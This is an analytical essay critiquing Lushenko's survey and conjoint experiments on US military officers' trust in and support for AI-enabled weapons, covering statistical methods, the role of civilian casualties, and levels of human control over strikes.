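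Lushenko attributes the gap between officers' support and trust mainly to military culture. In the podcast he and his colleagues released in May 2024, he said that senior officers had been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because top commanders call AI game-changing and say the military must use it to stay deadlier than its adversaries. In the magazine article, he suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace kinds of warfare that go against their own preferences. He adds that new Army and Navy concepts for fighting are based on minotaur warfare, which would explain why the gap appeared for that kind of warfare.

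This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Lushenko didn't vary what leaders wanted, and all the officers came from the same hierarchy. A researcher could test it directly by telling half of the officers that the Army's chief of staff had endorsed the system, then checking whether support rose while trust stayed the same.

Pressure to please the leadership could be expected to raise ratings of both trust and support, since an officer who felt it would presumably call the new system reliable as well as welcome. Pressure would make support exceed trust only if officers felt free to admit doubts but not to withhold support. That is plausible in a military, where a good subordinate may argue against a plan and then carry it out. But a high support rating might then mean only that the officer would go along with the decision.

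This would be the most worrying of the possible explanations, because commanders who saw wide support for a weapon might conclude that experienced officers thought it worked, and never hear about their doubts.

### Rivals and moral duty

Fear of falling behind rivals could also lead officers to support systems they distrust. In Lushenko's survey, officers who thought other countries' adoption of military AI compels the United States to adopt it too tended to trust it more. Officers who thought the United States has a moral obligation to use such technologies abroad tended to trust and support them more. Lushenko suggests these officers may have been thinking of uses such as disaster relief. Officers who believed military force is necessary to maintain global order were also more supportive. More educated officers were less trusting.

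These are correlations, because researchers cannot randomly assign officers' beliefs. Causation may well run the other way. An officer who already thinks military AI works has more reason to fear a rival getting it first and to think it wrong to leave it unused.

They also do little to explain why officers support systems they do not trust. Fear of rivals could explain this only if it raised support more than it raised trust, but Lushenko reports that it was associated with higher trust. The belief about global order is the only one he links to support but not to trust.

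The conjoint experiment is a cleaner test because Lushenko randomly varied which other country had adopted the technology: China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia. Officers' trust was about the same whichever country had it. A few officers, however, said they felt less confident when an adversary had the system. One reasoned that if China had adopted it, China might also have worked out how to counter it.

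That result counts against the idea that an arms race makes officers trust AI. But the conjoint experiment didn't measure support. If a rival's adoption of AI raises officers' support without changing their trust, that would produce the trust paradox, so fear of rivals remains a possible explanation. Adding a question about support to the experiment would largely settle whether it is the right one.

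Lushenko also thinks that officers value the speed of minotaur warfare. Senior leaders believe the key to beating a major power is to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, and removing human approval does that. An officer could expect a system to make more mistakes than a person and still think the speed worth it. This would explain why officers supported machine oversight in tactics but not in strategy, where saving a few minutes usually matters less. But Lushenko infers this motive from the pattern of ratings and has no separate evidence for it.

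### Supporting a system in order to test it

An officer may also support a system to get the evidence she needs to decide whether to trust it. Suppose a colonel reads about a program that assigns targets to artillery. She has never used it and has seen no test results, so she gives it a 2 for trust. She also thinks the Army should buy a few copies and test them on a range to find out where they fail, so she gives it a 4 for support.

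The officers in the experiment rated a technology from a short description. Lushenko recommends more testing and experimentation, and cites a former Air Force colonel who warned that operators find it hard to predict how a system will perform against an enemy who adapts. Given that difficulty, low trust seems sensible.

Henschke said on the same podcast that trust is an unquestioning attitude, which can be dangerous in important military decisions. He wants the military to encourage officers to question AI. He also distinguished trust from trustworthiness, because officers may trust a system more or less than its performance deserves. By his account, an officer who supports a system but has doubts about it may be just what the military needs. The gap between support and trust would be a problem only if the doubts did not affect how the military tested and used the system.

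Lushenko left officers to interpret "trust" for themselves, so some may have used it in something closer to Henschke's sense. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with the American public that handled this better by measuring trust in a system's reliability separately from interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another. No one seems to have asked American officers about both kinds of trust.

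Officers might also accept a system they doubt as long as a person can step in. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* provides some evidence for this. In surveys from 2023 and 2025, students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks, provided that a human stayed on the loop.

Lushenko's results don't fit the supervision explanation, however. The gap between support and trust was clearest in the minotaur group, where machines were in charge. If human supervision let officers support systems they didn't trust, the gap should have been widest in the centaur and mosaic groups, where humans were in charge. The finding is also hard to reconcile with officers' dislike of full autonomy in the conjoint experiment.

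Officers may support AI systems they do not trust because they want the military to test them. This could apply to unsupervised systems as well as supervised ones, since the military can test both. It explains the gap between support and trust at least as well as pressure from leaders does, and is much less alarming. To decide between the two explanations, surveys would need to ask officers what they are supporting. An officer who wants a weapon on a test range and an officer who would take it into combat next month could both have rated their support 4 out of 5.

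## Which features of a system raise or lower officers' trust

In October 2023 Lushenko also ran a conjoint experiment at the two war colleges. He described hypothetical AI systems to nearly a hundred officers, varied nine features of each system at random, and asked how much they trusted it. Civilian casualties affected the ratings far more than any other feature. Officers also trusted a system more if it was very precise and if it was regulated, but whether it flew and which other countries had one made little difference.

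### Nine scenarios with nine features

Political scientists often use conjoint experiments to study how people judge candidates for office. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto 2014), 311 people judged presidential candidates who differed in eight attributes, including age, religion, income and education. Candidates who had served in the military scored 0.03 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than candidates who had not.

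Lushenko used the same approach for military technology. Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army starts using a new AI-enabled military technology against an equally powerful enemy. The officer then read a list of circumstances and outcomes, with one entry for each feature, and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. Each officer did this nine times, with a new random list each time.

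| Feature | Baseline | Other levels |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Aerial | Ground, space |
| Purpose | Strikes | Non-lethal tasks, including intelligence collection, protection and communication relay |
| Precision | Moderate | Substantial, maximum |
| Autonomy | Mixed (human and machine share control) | Manual, full |
| Civilian casualties | 0–2 | Higher bands, including 20–22 and 200–220 |
| Friendly soldiers saved | 0–2 | Higher bands, including 20–22 and 200–220 |
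| Contribution to the mission | Medium | Low, high |
| Regulation | None | US, international |
| Another country using the system | Saudi Arabia | China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel |

The researcher chooses one level of each feature as the baseline and compares the others with it. Lushenko chose strikes as a baseline because they are the most contested use of remote weapons, and an aerial platform because drones are one of the main uses of military AI.

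He chose the level of each feature at random, independently of the other features, with every level equally likely. The levels in the table allow more than 50,000 different systems, so two officers can rarely have rated the same one. The analysis therefore compares ratings by feature, for example between all systems with maximum precision and all those with moderate precision. Both groups contain about the same mix of platforms, purposes and casualties, so apart from chance, precision is the best explanation for any difference in their ratings.

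A long list of features may also encourage honest answers. Hainmueller and his co-authors point out that it gives respondents other ways to justify a sensitive choice. An officer can give a low rating to the kind of system that senior leaders praise without appearing to oppose AI, because another feature on the list could explain the rating.

Drawing each feature independently produces some systems that make little sense. Lushenko admits that officers could read about a communication relay that caused civilian casualties. He defends this by arguing that military planners also work with poor information and with AI whose workings they can't see. But an officer who reads that a radio relay has killed two hundred civilians is more likely to be baffled than uncertain, which makes the trust rating hard to interpret. Hainmueller and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment on immigration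 by ruling out impossible combinations, such as a doctor who had never been to college. Lushenko could have limited the casualties for non-lethal systems in the same way.

### Marginal means and AMCEs

Lushenko converted each rating *r* on the five-point scale into a score *Y* between 0 and 1:

*Y* = (*r* − 1) / 4

A neutral rating of 3 becomes 0.5, and each point on the original scale is worth 0.25.

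He then summarised the scores in two ways. The marginal mean of a level is the average score of all the systems that have it. If *l* is a level of one feature and *A* is the random combination of the other eight features, then

MM(*l*) = E[*Y*(*l*, *A*)]

where E stands for the average over all officers and all combinations.

The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the average change in the score when one feature moves from its baseline level *l*₀ to another level *l* and the rest of the system stays the same:

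AMCE(*l*) = E[*Y*(*l*, *A*) − *Y*(*l*₀, *A*)] = MM(*l*) − MM(*l*₀)

Systems with maximum precision had an average score of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for systems with moderate precision. The difference, 0.11, is the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of maximum precision. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AMCE is the difference between two such averages, called marginal means.

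Researchers usually estimate all the AMCEs together with a linear regression. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) explain in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* that if the features vary independently, the regression recovers each AMCE even when a feature's effect depends on the rest of the system. The AMCE is then an average of those different effects. For example, precision might matter a great deal for a strike weapon and very little for a radio relay, and its AMCE would be somewhere in between.

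Lushenko's officers rated their trust on a five-point scale. For ratings, as Hainmueller and colleagues explain, the average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the expected change in the rating. Lushenko instead describes it as a change in the probability that officers trust a system, which suits experiments in which people choose between two options. An AMCE of 0.11 means that the average rating rose by 0.44 of a point, or 11% of the distance from 1 to 5. It doesn't mean that an extra 11% of officers trusted the system. The rise could occur if 44 in every hundred officers rated the more precise system one point higher, or if 11 in every hundred went from 1 to 5.

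### The size of each effect

The table gives the main AMCEs that Lushenko reports, except those for autonomy. The 95% intervals are approximate. For the positive effects, they are the widest intervals that fit the reported significance level. For civilian casualties, the significance level only loosely limits the interval's width, so the interval is calculated as if the estimate were about as precise as those for purpose.

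| Change from the baseline | AMCE | On the five-point scale | Significance | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 | +0.44 | p < 0.001 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| No regulation to international regulation | +0.09 | +0.36 | p < 0.01 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 | +0.28 | p < 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Strikes to protection | +0.05 | +0.20 | p < 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
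| Medium to high contribution to the mission | +0.05 | +0.20 | p < 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.10 |
| Fewest to most civilian casualties | −0.31 | −1.24 | p < 0.001 | −0.37 to −0.25 |

These figures hardly changed when Lushenko controlled for the officers' characteristics and attitudes. The effect of international regulation rose to 0.10 and the effect of a high contribution to the mission fell to 0.04.

Most of the effects are typical in size for a conjoint experiment. Molitor and colleagues put roughly the middle half of effects in published conjoint studies between 0.02 and 0.12. The effect of civilian casualties is far outside that range.

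Trust rose mostly between substantial and maximum precision. Lushenko reports an average score of 0.59 for moderate precision (95% interval 0.56–0.63), 0.62 for substantial precision (0.59–0.65) and 0.70 for maximum precision (0.67–0.73). Improving a mediocre target-recognition program to a fairly good one might therefore gain almost no trust among officers like these.

Officers gave regulated systems higher scores than unregulated ones, but on average it made little difference whether the regulation was international or American. The average score was 0.67 under international regulation (0.64–0.70) and 0.66 under US regulation (0.63–0.69), and the difference was not statistically significant. Subtracting the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.09 from 0.67 gives a score of about 0.58 for unregulated systems.

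Lushenko nevertheless emphasizes international oversight. He suggests that leaders could build trust by explaining how US policy on autonomous weapons fits with international law, and he quotes an officer who trusted American regulators but also wanted international ones to make sure the United States followed international law. That officer's reasoning doesn't seem typical of the group. In his Modern War Institute article, Lushenko goes further and says that officers trust these systems more when their use "aligns with international law". But the experiment varied who regulated the system, and a system regulated only by the United States could still comply with the law of war.

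The effect of mission success is small partly because the table compares the middle level with the highest, whereas for civilian casualties it compares the lowest with the highest. Moving from a low to a high contribution to the mission may well have had a larger effect. The AMCEs are therefore a poor guide to which features officers care about most. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) recommends marginal means for describing what people favour, since these do not depend on a baseline.

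Officers also appear less sceptical in the marginal means than in Lushenko's 2024 summary, which says they question the merits of working alongside AI. The average score was around 0.65, or 3.6 on the five-point scale, which is between neutral and trusting. Even systems with the highest civilian casualties scored 0.47 (0.43–0.50), or about 2.9, just below neutral.

### Civilian deaths and soldiers' lives

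If systems with the most civilian casualties scored 0.47, which was 0.31 below the baseline of two civilian deaths or fewer, then the baseline systems must have scored about 0.78. That is higher than the average for any other feature level Lushenko mentions, including maximum precision. One officer objected to a system that could kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save no more than two soldiers, so the highest casualty level probably included deaths in the thousands.

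One officer judged systems by the "ratio of civilian casualties to US soldiers saved", and was willing to accept civilian deaths as long as the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Another compared estimated civilian deaths with estimated military deaths. Officers' trust ratings broadly fit these comments. According to Lushenko, 200–220 civilian deaths lowered trust by about as much as saving the same number of soldiers raised it, although overall trust depended more on civilian deaths.

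Saving a few soldiers had a small effect. Systems that saved at most two scored 0.58 (0.54–0.61). Lushenko also reports a statistically insignificant average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.04 for the "lowest protection of soldiers". The lowest level is the baseline, so its AMCE is zero by definition, and the figure presumably refers to the next level up, 20–22 soldiers saved.

Lushenko concludes that officers expect to lose at least 20 to 22 soldiers in war, or about two squads. He thinks this contradicts scholars who argue that remote weapons have made war "post-heroic", meaning that soldiers no longer share the danger. The conclusion doesn't follow, because his experiment varied how many soldiers a system saved but never how many died. An officer may think that saving twenty lives is weak evidence about a new technology in a war between great powers, without regarding the loss of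 twenty soldiers as acceptable. The true effect may also be larger than 0.04, since an experiment of this size often misses effects about that large.

A more basic problem with the casualty result is that Lushenko's definition of trust covers only reliability, but a weapon can perform exactly as expected and kill hundreds of civilians because a commander decided that the target was worth it. The officers may have taken the deaths as a sign that the system had malfunctioned, or they may have used the trust scale to express disapproval of the outcome. Lushenko seems to accept the second explanation in the Modern War Institute article, where he says that moral considerations greatly shape trust. If so, the ratings reflect something closer to approval than his definition allows, and may overlap with what he called "support" in the five-group experiment. An experiment would help to separate the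 two explanations if it told some officers that commanders had foreseen the casualties and others that the software had misidentified its targets.

All the hypothetical systems used AI, so the experiment can't show whether officers hold AI to a stricter standard than other weapons. Officers would presumably also lose trust in a crewed bomber that killed a thousand civilians.

A larger study of Israeli military personnel suggests that concern about civilians does affect how people treat a machine's advice. Its abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The study tested a close replica of a real decision aid for targeting in two experiments with 2,015 people. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high, and features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced it. Participants were deciding on specific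 recommendations, which is better evidence than a general rating of trust. Still, one would hope to see some reluctance to approve a strike that would kill many civilians, whoever recommended it.

### Whether other strengths make up for civilian deaths

Suppose the Army is considering two strike systems. System A has moderate precision, no regulator and a medium contribution to the mission, and it kills at most two civilians. System B has maximum precision, international regulation and a high contribution to the mission, but it causes civilian casualties in the highest band. The systems are otherwise the same. Adding up the AMCEs gives the expected difference in trust:

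B − A = 0.11 + 0.09 + 0.05 − 0.31 = −0.06

System B's three advantages are together worth 0.25 points, which is not enough to make up for the civilian deaths. Officers would be expected to rate system B about a quarter of a point lower than system A on the five-point scale. If system A averaged 3.5, system B would average about 3.3.

If the four estimates are roughly independent, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −0.18 to 0.06, so the data are compatible with officers trusting the two systems equally or trusting system B slightly more. A much safer conclusion is that no single advantage comes close to making up for the deaths.

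The sum also assumes additivity, meaning that each feature has the same effect whatever the others are. The individual AMCEs are valid without this assumption, which could easily be false here. An officer who reads that a very precise system has killed a thousand civilians may stop believing that it is precise, or may conclude that someone aimed it at them. Precision would then add less than 0.11 to system B's total, and the true gap would be wider than 0.06.

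Lushenko found some evidence that a system's features interact in their effect on officers' trust. Officers trusted a system less when it killed more than 20–22 civilians, however much it contributed to the mission. They typically trusted a system only if it both contributed a lot to the mission and saved more than 200–220 soldiers. He also found that full autonomy reduced trust more when the system carried out strikes.

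The most direct test would be to average the ratings of systems with all four of system B's features. But only about one scenario in a hundred would have had that combination, or perhaps ten ratings in the whole experiment.

### Platforms, other countries and Congress

Officers rated their trust in ground, air and space systems about the same, and one told Lushenko that the "domain was unimportant". Lushenko had expected them to trust AI more on the ground, because ground combat is more vivid to people who have lived through it.

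He had also expected officers to trust a system more if an adversary used it too, but which country used it made little difference. Nearly all the officers identified China and Russia as adversaries and France and Israel as allies or partners, so confusion about the countries can't explain the result.

However, neither result shows that these features are irrelevant. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, warn that researchers often draw this conclusion from an AMCE near zero, which shows only that the average effect is weak. If one officer found a system more credible because China had adopted it, and another worried that China had learned how to defeat it, their ratings could cancel out. Officers might also prefer ground systems for strikes and space systems for intelligence, which the average for each platform would not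 show.

The experiment could also have missed modest average effects. Each of the six countries appeared in only about 140 ratings. If the ratings are treated as independent, the rough formula used above for the five-group experiment gives a comparison of two countries an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if it was at least 0.10, or 0.4 of a point. For two platforms, with about 280 ratings each, the threshold is 0.07. A country could therefore have had an effect as large as the 0.07 reported for intelligence collection without it showing up clearly.

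Lushenko did not include congressional approval in his scenarios, but asked officers about it after they had rated the systems. Those who endorsed congressional approval for military AI had rated the systems 0.14 higher, a difference significant only at the 10% level. He describes this as congressional authorisation enhancing trust, and suggests that politicians' approval may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong.

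Officers may think that way, but none of them rated a system that Congress had approved against one that it had not. The figure compares officers with different views of Congress's role. Those who think well of that role may also think well of institutions in general, including those that buy and test weapons. Rating nine systems first may also have influenced officers' answers about Congress.

The congressional result, at 0.14, is larger than the effect of maximum precision but far less certain, with a 95% interval of very roughly −0.03 to 0.31, because it depends more on the number of officers in the experiment. Each officer rated systems with different levels of precision, so the effect of precision can be estimated by comparing the same officer's ratings. But an officer's view of Congress was the same for all nine ratings, so the congressional result compares two groups of officers that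 together contain fewer than a hundred people.

### What a hundred officers can show

Lushenko says that his 800-odd ratings give the experiment "strong statistical power". They are worth less than that number suggests, because an officer who is generally suspicious of AI will tend to give low scores to all nine systems. A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If *n* officers each give *m* ratings, and the correlation between two ratings by the same officer is *ρ*, then an overall average is only as precise as one based on this many independent ratings:

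*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 95 officers, nine ratings each and a correlation of 0.3, chosen only for illustration, the 855 ratings are worth about 250 independent ones.

The loss of precision is usually smaller for average marginal component effects (AMCEs), because a suspicious officer gives lower scores on both sides of a comparison. But officers also differ in how much each feature matters to them. Some may care a great deal about regulation and others not at all, and giving the same hundred people more scenarios would not show how common each view is among officers in general.

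Lushenko accounts for repeated answers by using clustered standard errors, which treat the officers as independent of one another but allow any pattern among one officer's ratings. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend this method for typical surveys, which have at least several hundred respondents. For smaller samples, they say a block bootstrap may work better. This method repeatedly draws officers at random from the sample, with all their ratings and with repeats allowed, and recalculates the results each time to see how much they vary. With a hundred officers, the two methods would probably give similar answers for the large effects, but the choice of method could make a difference for effects that only just reached significance.

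The number of comparisons is a bigger concern. With nine features, Lushenko estimated at least 22 AMCEs and treated results as significant at the 10% level. Even if no feature had any effect, about two estimates would be significant by chance. Molitor and colleagues recommend adjusting for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common adjustment, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which would lower the usual 5% threshold to about 0.2%. The effects of civilian casualties and maximum precision meet that threshold. The effect of international regulation clearly meets it only in the version with controls, and the effects of intelligence collection, protection and mission success probably don't meet it.

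The smaller effects are probably overestimates too. In *Subjects, Trials, and Levels*, Stefanelli and Lukac (2020) simulated conjoint experiments and found that when the number of respondents multiplied by the number of tasks is below 3,000, small but significant effects are especially likely to be exaggerated or to have the wrong sign. Lushenko had fewer than 1,000. The problem was worst for effects below 0.03, and his are all larger, so the signs are probably right. A rating also carries more information than a choice between two options, so comparing his study with typical conjoint studies slightly overstates the problem. But the true effect of a high contribution to the mission, for example, could easily be half of the reported 0.05.

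To check whether officers were answering carefully, Lushenko also showed each of them one scenario twice, before and after the nine others. The two answers agreed 87% of the time, which is high for a five-point scale. This is also some evidence for the method's assumption that earlier scenarios don't affect later ratings. That assumption could fail if, for example, officers who had just read about a thousand dead civilians rated the next system more generously. However, the survey was short, so some officers may have remembered their first answer.

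Another check used completion times, with limits of one and ten minutes. The one-minute minimum is very lenient. Even an officer who took two minutes and spent no time on the other questions would have had only about ten seconds to read the nine facts in each scenario. Anyone reading that fast would probably look for the most striking fact, such as the number of dead civilians, and pay less attention to the rest. Lushenko reports that his results held up when he controlled for attentiveness, but comparing fast and slow readers would show whether haste inflated the effect of casualties.

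### Battlefield or war room

Lushenko has presented these data in two ways. His January 2024 article for the Modern War Institute, which Brookings republished six days later, presented them as a study of AI on the battlefield. In June 2025, he presented the work at a British International Studies Association conference as a study of AI in strategic-level decision-making. The journal version, published in January 2026 in a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, describes the results as the first experimental evidence of military trust in AI during crisis escalation.

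The scenario fits the first description much better. The war has already begun, so nobody is deciding whether to start one. Army forces are using a new technology, and the officer learns its platform, its precision, and how many people it has killed or saved. No president or cabinet appears, and nobody receives advice about whether to escalate. A few of the purposes, such as intelligence collection, could inform strategy, but the officers had no reason to imagine a system that recommends a strategy.

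Lushenko argues that the results still apply to strategy. The scenario describes a major war between powerful countries, in which he expects ground forces to decide the strategic outcome. His main argument is that attitudes carry over because the same officers have to connect tactics to strategic aims, such as deterring an enemy or ending a war. He also cites a study of senior British officers, who used a similar set of factors to judge tactical, operational and strategic uses. That study's title refers to human augmentation in defence, not AI, so it may be weak support for a claim about trust in software.

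The main argument has some merit, since a colonel who wants a targeting program to be accurate will surely want the same of software that advises on strategy. But several of the features have no obvious equivalent in strategic advice. It is unclear what would count as a false positive when software recommends a naval blockade, or how an officer would work out how many civilians its advice had killed. Bad strategic advice is also harder to detect than a misidentified tank, because no one may ever learn whether a different strategy would have ended a war sooner.

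Lushenko cites research showing that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. He takes this as a sign that they think carefully about how a technology works, but it also counts against the assumption that their attitudes carry over from one setting to the other. So does his five-group experiment, in which trust was below the baseline for strategic uses but not clearly below it for tactical ones. The experiment doesn't refute his argument, because officers could still give weight to the same features at both levels while trusting strategic AI less overall. But it does mean that the average score of 0.65 should not be read as officers' trust in AI that advises on strategy.

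He invites researchers who doubt that attitudes carry over to add scenarios about strategic decisions, such as how to deter an attack or end a war. Randomly assigning half the officers to those scenarios and half to the original ones would show whether precision, regulation and civilian casualties matter as much when the AI advises a commander-in-chief as when it guides a missile.

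## How much human control officers want over strikes

In Lushenko's conjoint experiment, officers most trusted systems in which a person and a machine shared control, which Lushenko calls "mixed-initiative". These systems had an average trust score of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.65–0.71). Officers trusted fully autonomous systems least, with an average of 0.59 (0.56–0.62). Trust in manually operated systems fell in between and differed significantly from trust in the other two.

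Full autonomy lowered trust, as Lushenko had predicted, and this is one of the best-supported results in the experiment. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of full autonomy was −0.09, or about a third of a point on the five-point scale, with or without controls. The p-value was below 0.001, so the effect remains significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The 95% interval is no wider than about −0.14 to −0.04.

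Maximum precision, with an AMCE of 0.11, would offset that loss. If the two effects simply add up, officers would rate a fully autonomous system with maximum precision about the same as a mixed-initiative system with moderate precision. On average, then, officers did not treat human control as an absolute requirement. Some may still reject any system that runs without a person, but an average can't show how many.

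Manual systems probably averaged about 0.64. That score would give the three autonomy averages a mean of 0.64, the same as the three precision averages. The two means should be about equal because every level of a feature was equally likely to appear.

Lushenko interprets officers' lower trust in manual systems as a sign that they struggle to decide how much oversight is right. A simpler explanation is that the scenario introduced every system as AI-enabled, and an AI-enabled weapon with no autonomy sounds like one whose AI does nothing. An officer could reasonably doubt that such a weapon would perform well against an equally powerful enemy.

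The American public reacted less strongly to full autonomy than officers did. In the 2022 survey by Kreps and colleagues, from which Lushenko took his levels of autonomy, people trusted manual and mixed-initiative systems about equally. Going from mixed-initiative to full autonomy lowered their trust by about 0.035 on a 0-to-1 scale, less than half the drop among officers. But they were mostly rating civilian uses such as cars and surgery, so the difference may have little to do with being an officer.

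### Strikes and other tasks

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose officers' trust in a mixed-initiative system is 0.70 when it collects intelligence and 0.60 when it carries out strikes. If full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 in both roles, the scores would fall to 0.61 and 0.51. The features would interact if officers minded full autonomy more in a weapon, because the score for strikes would then fall by more than the score for intelligence.

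Lushenko reports an effect of −0.12 (p < 0.01) for full autonomy combined with strikes. This could be the total fall in trust when a strike system becomes fully autonomous, or only the part beyond the fall that full autonomy causes in other systems. The table continues the example under each interpretation, assuming that strikes were one of four equally common purposes and that the average fall across all four was 0.09.

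| | Intelligence collection | Strikes | Extra fall for strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-initiative | 0.70 | 0.60 | – |
| Fully autonomous, if 0.12 is the whole fall for strikes | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Fully autonomous, if 0.12 is a further fall | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

If 0.12 is a further fall in trust, full autonomy reduces trust in strike systems three times as much as in other systems. If it is the whole fall, the difference is only 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero in an experiment of this size. Only about 70 of the ratings can have been for fully autonomous strike systems.

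Lushenko says that he made the level of autonomy depend on the purpose, which better fits the whole fall in trust. It is therefore safe to say that officers trust strike systems less when they are fully autonomous, but much less certain that they object to full autonomy more in strikes than in other tasks. Lushenko's Modern War Institute article does, however, describe a sharp drop in trust for autonomous lethal operations.

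He also reports that officers trusted mixed-initiative systems more when their purpose was non-lethal. Trust rose by 0.10 for intelligence collection, which was significant only at the 10% level, and by 0.11 each for relaying communications and protection. One officer wrote of trusting AI more "for operations other than strikes, like humanitarian relief".

Officers may not prefer shared control for strikes. The score of 0.68 covers every purpose, and most were non-lethal. Averaged over all three levels of autonomy, protection scored only 0.05 higher than strikes. If the gap between protection and strikes was 0.11 under mixed-initiative control and at least as wide under full autonomy, it must have disappeared or reversed under manual control. That would mean officers trusted a manually operated strike system at least as much as a mixed-initiative one. Each combination had few ratings, so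 this is only weak evidence that officers may want tighter control over strikes than the overall average suggests.

### Whether autonomy and purpose interact for the public

Lushenko cites two studies of the American public as evidence of the same interaction. In the more recent one, Zwald and colleagues ran three survey experiments on a representative sample. They varied how much control a human or a machine had over a battlefield system, then measured support for using force, trust in the system and how much people blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians.

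Autonomy had little effect on the public's trust in a system's reliability. As the machine's autonomy increased, interpersonal trust fell and people blamed the operator less. None of these main findings is about the system's purpose, so they give little support to the idea that autonomy matters more for strikes.

Lushenko asked officers a single question about trust and meant it to cover reliability. If officers resemble the public, they may have rated fully autonomous systems lower because there was no person to rely on, not because they expected more malfunctions. In that case, better test results might not restore all of the lost trust.

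The other study is by Michael Horowitz and appears to be the 2015 American experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes. Support for autonomous weapons was 61% when they protected US soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, and 41% when they were offensive and no more effective. This comparison changes purpose and effectiveness together. It also covers only autonomous weapons, and people might prefer protective weapons to offensive ones by the same margin if a human controlled them.

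In Kreps and colleagues' second experiment, however, people trusted and supported armed drones more when AI replaced human judgment than when it enhanced it. For social media moderation, they preferred AI that enhanced human judgment. The researchers suggest that people may not know how drones work, may overestimate how much AI drones already contain, or may be more open to fully autonomous drones than scholars assume. The evidence on public opinion therefore doesn't show that people object to autonomy most when a machine carries out strikes.

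### The reasons officers gave

Lushenko let officers explain their ratings in their own words, and they asked for different amounts of human control. One distrusted "autonomous systems that lack human oversight", and might be satisfied with a supervisor who could stop the system. Another wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision", and seems to want a person to approve each strike.

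A third officer was willing to consider strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", but wanted them to be more than 95% accurate. In Kreps and colleagues' survey, moderate precision meant a system was right 85% of the time, substantial precision 90% and maximum precision 99%. If Lushenko kept those definitions as well as the labels, only maximum precision would have met this officer's requirement.

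The remark about accountability also fits Zwald and colleagues' finding that people hold the operator less responsible for a mistake when a machine chooses the target. It may then be unclear who else should answer for the mistake. Commanders have a practical interest in this because the military may hold them responsible instead.

These are a few comments from nearly a hundred officers. They show which reasons some officers had, but not how common each reason was.

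### What "mixed-initiative" meant

Kreps and colleagues described a fully autonomous system as one with "no human in the loop". A mixed-initiative system had a switch that passed control between a person and the machine, and in a manual system the person had no help from the machine. Lushenko says he replicated this range of autonomy, so the officers probably read very similar descriptions.

The survey's label for a switch between human and machine control leaves open whether anyone is watching the machine and who holds control at the moment of attack, so it does not mean the same thing as a human on the loop. A crew might fly a drone by hand to the target area and then switch it to automatic for the attack, or let the software fly the route and take over before firing. Both cases fit the label, but a person makes the decision to kill only in the second.

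The researchers describe the middle level in different ways. Kreps and colleagues call it "human-in-the-loop" in their results. In the Modern War Institute article, Lushenko says "not fully autonomous" means that humans supervise the system's use, which sounds like a human on the loop. Officers taking the survey had to choose between these meanings without help.

The label for full autonomy is ambiguous too. Strictly speaking, a weapon that attacks unless a supervisor stops it has no human in the loop, because the supervisor is "on the loop." The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also counts such a weapon as autonomous. Officers who know this vocabulary may have been thinking of supervised weapons when they gave fully autonomous systems low ratings, while others may have pictured a machine that nobody could stop.

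### Approving each strike or supervising the system

Officers already know armed drones, but writers classify the human role in them differently. Kreps and colleagues say that drones still need a human in the loop to authorise strikes. Lushenko's 2026 article gives semi-autonomous drones as an example of a human on the loop. Lushenko's 2023 magazine article describes the MQ-9 Reaper as a semi-autonomous system under human control. It can adjust its own height and speed for terrain and weather while people make the targeting decisions.

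Researchers also disagree about newer aircraft. Lushenko uses the Air Force's "Loyal Wingman", an uncrewed jet meant to fly with crewed fighters, as an example of a system with no human oversight. Kreps and colleagues cite it as an example of teamwork, in which a fighter pilot deploys and manoeuvres the drones.

Two officers could have given the same trust rating, 4 out of 5, while understanding "mixed-initiative" differently. An officer who thought of a Reaper drone would have been endorsing the current practice, in which a person decides on every strike. Another who had served on a ship with the Aegis combat system might have taken sharing control with a machine to mean switching on the automatic mode and watching. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists Aegis, the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile system as weapons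 that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot.

The experiment therefore shows that officers trust a system more when people have some control over it, but not whether they would accept a person supervising the system instead of approving each strike. That choice matters most for the speed of an attack, because a person who must approve every strike slows the whole operation, while a supervisor slows it only by intervening.

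Rebensky and colleagues tested the difference directly in a simulated surveillance task, summarised in the 2022 editorial *Assuring trustworthiness of autonomous systems as intelligent and ethical teammates*. Participants worked with four drones to find enemy targets and choose the safest route for a convoy. In one condition, the drones classified each target as friendly or enemy and the participant had to confirm, while in another the classification stood unless the participant vetoed it. Two other conditions used less automation.

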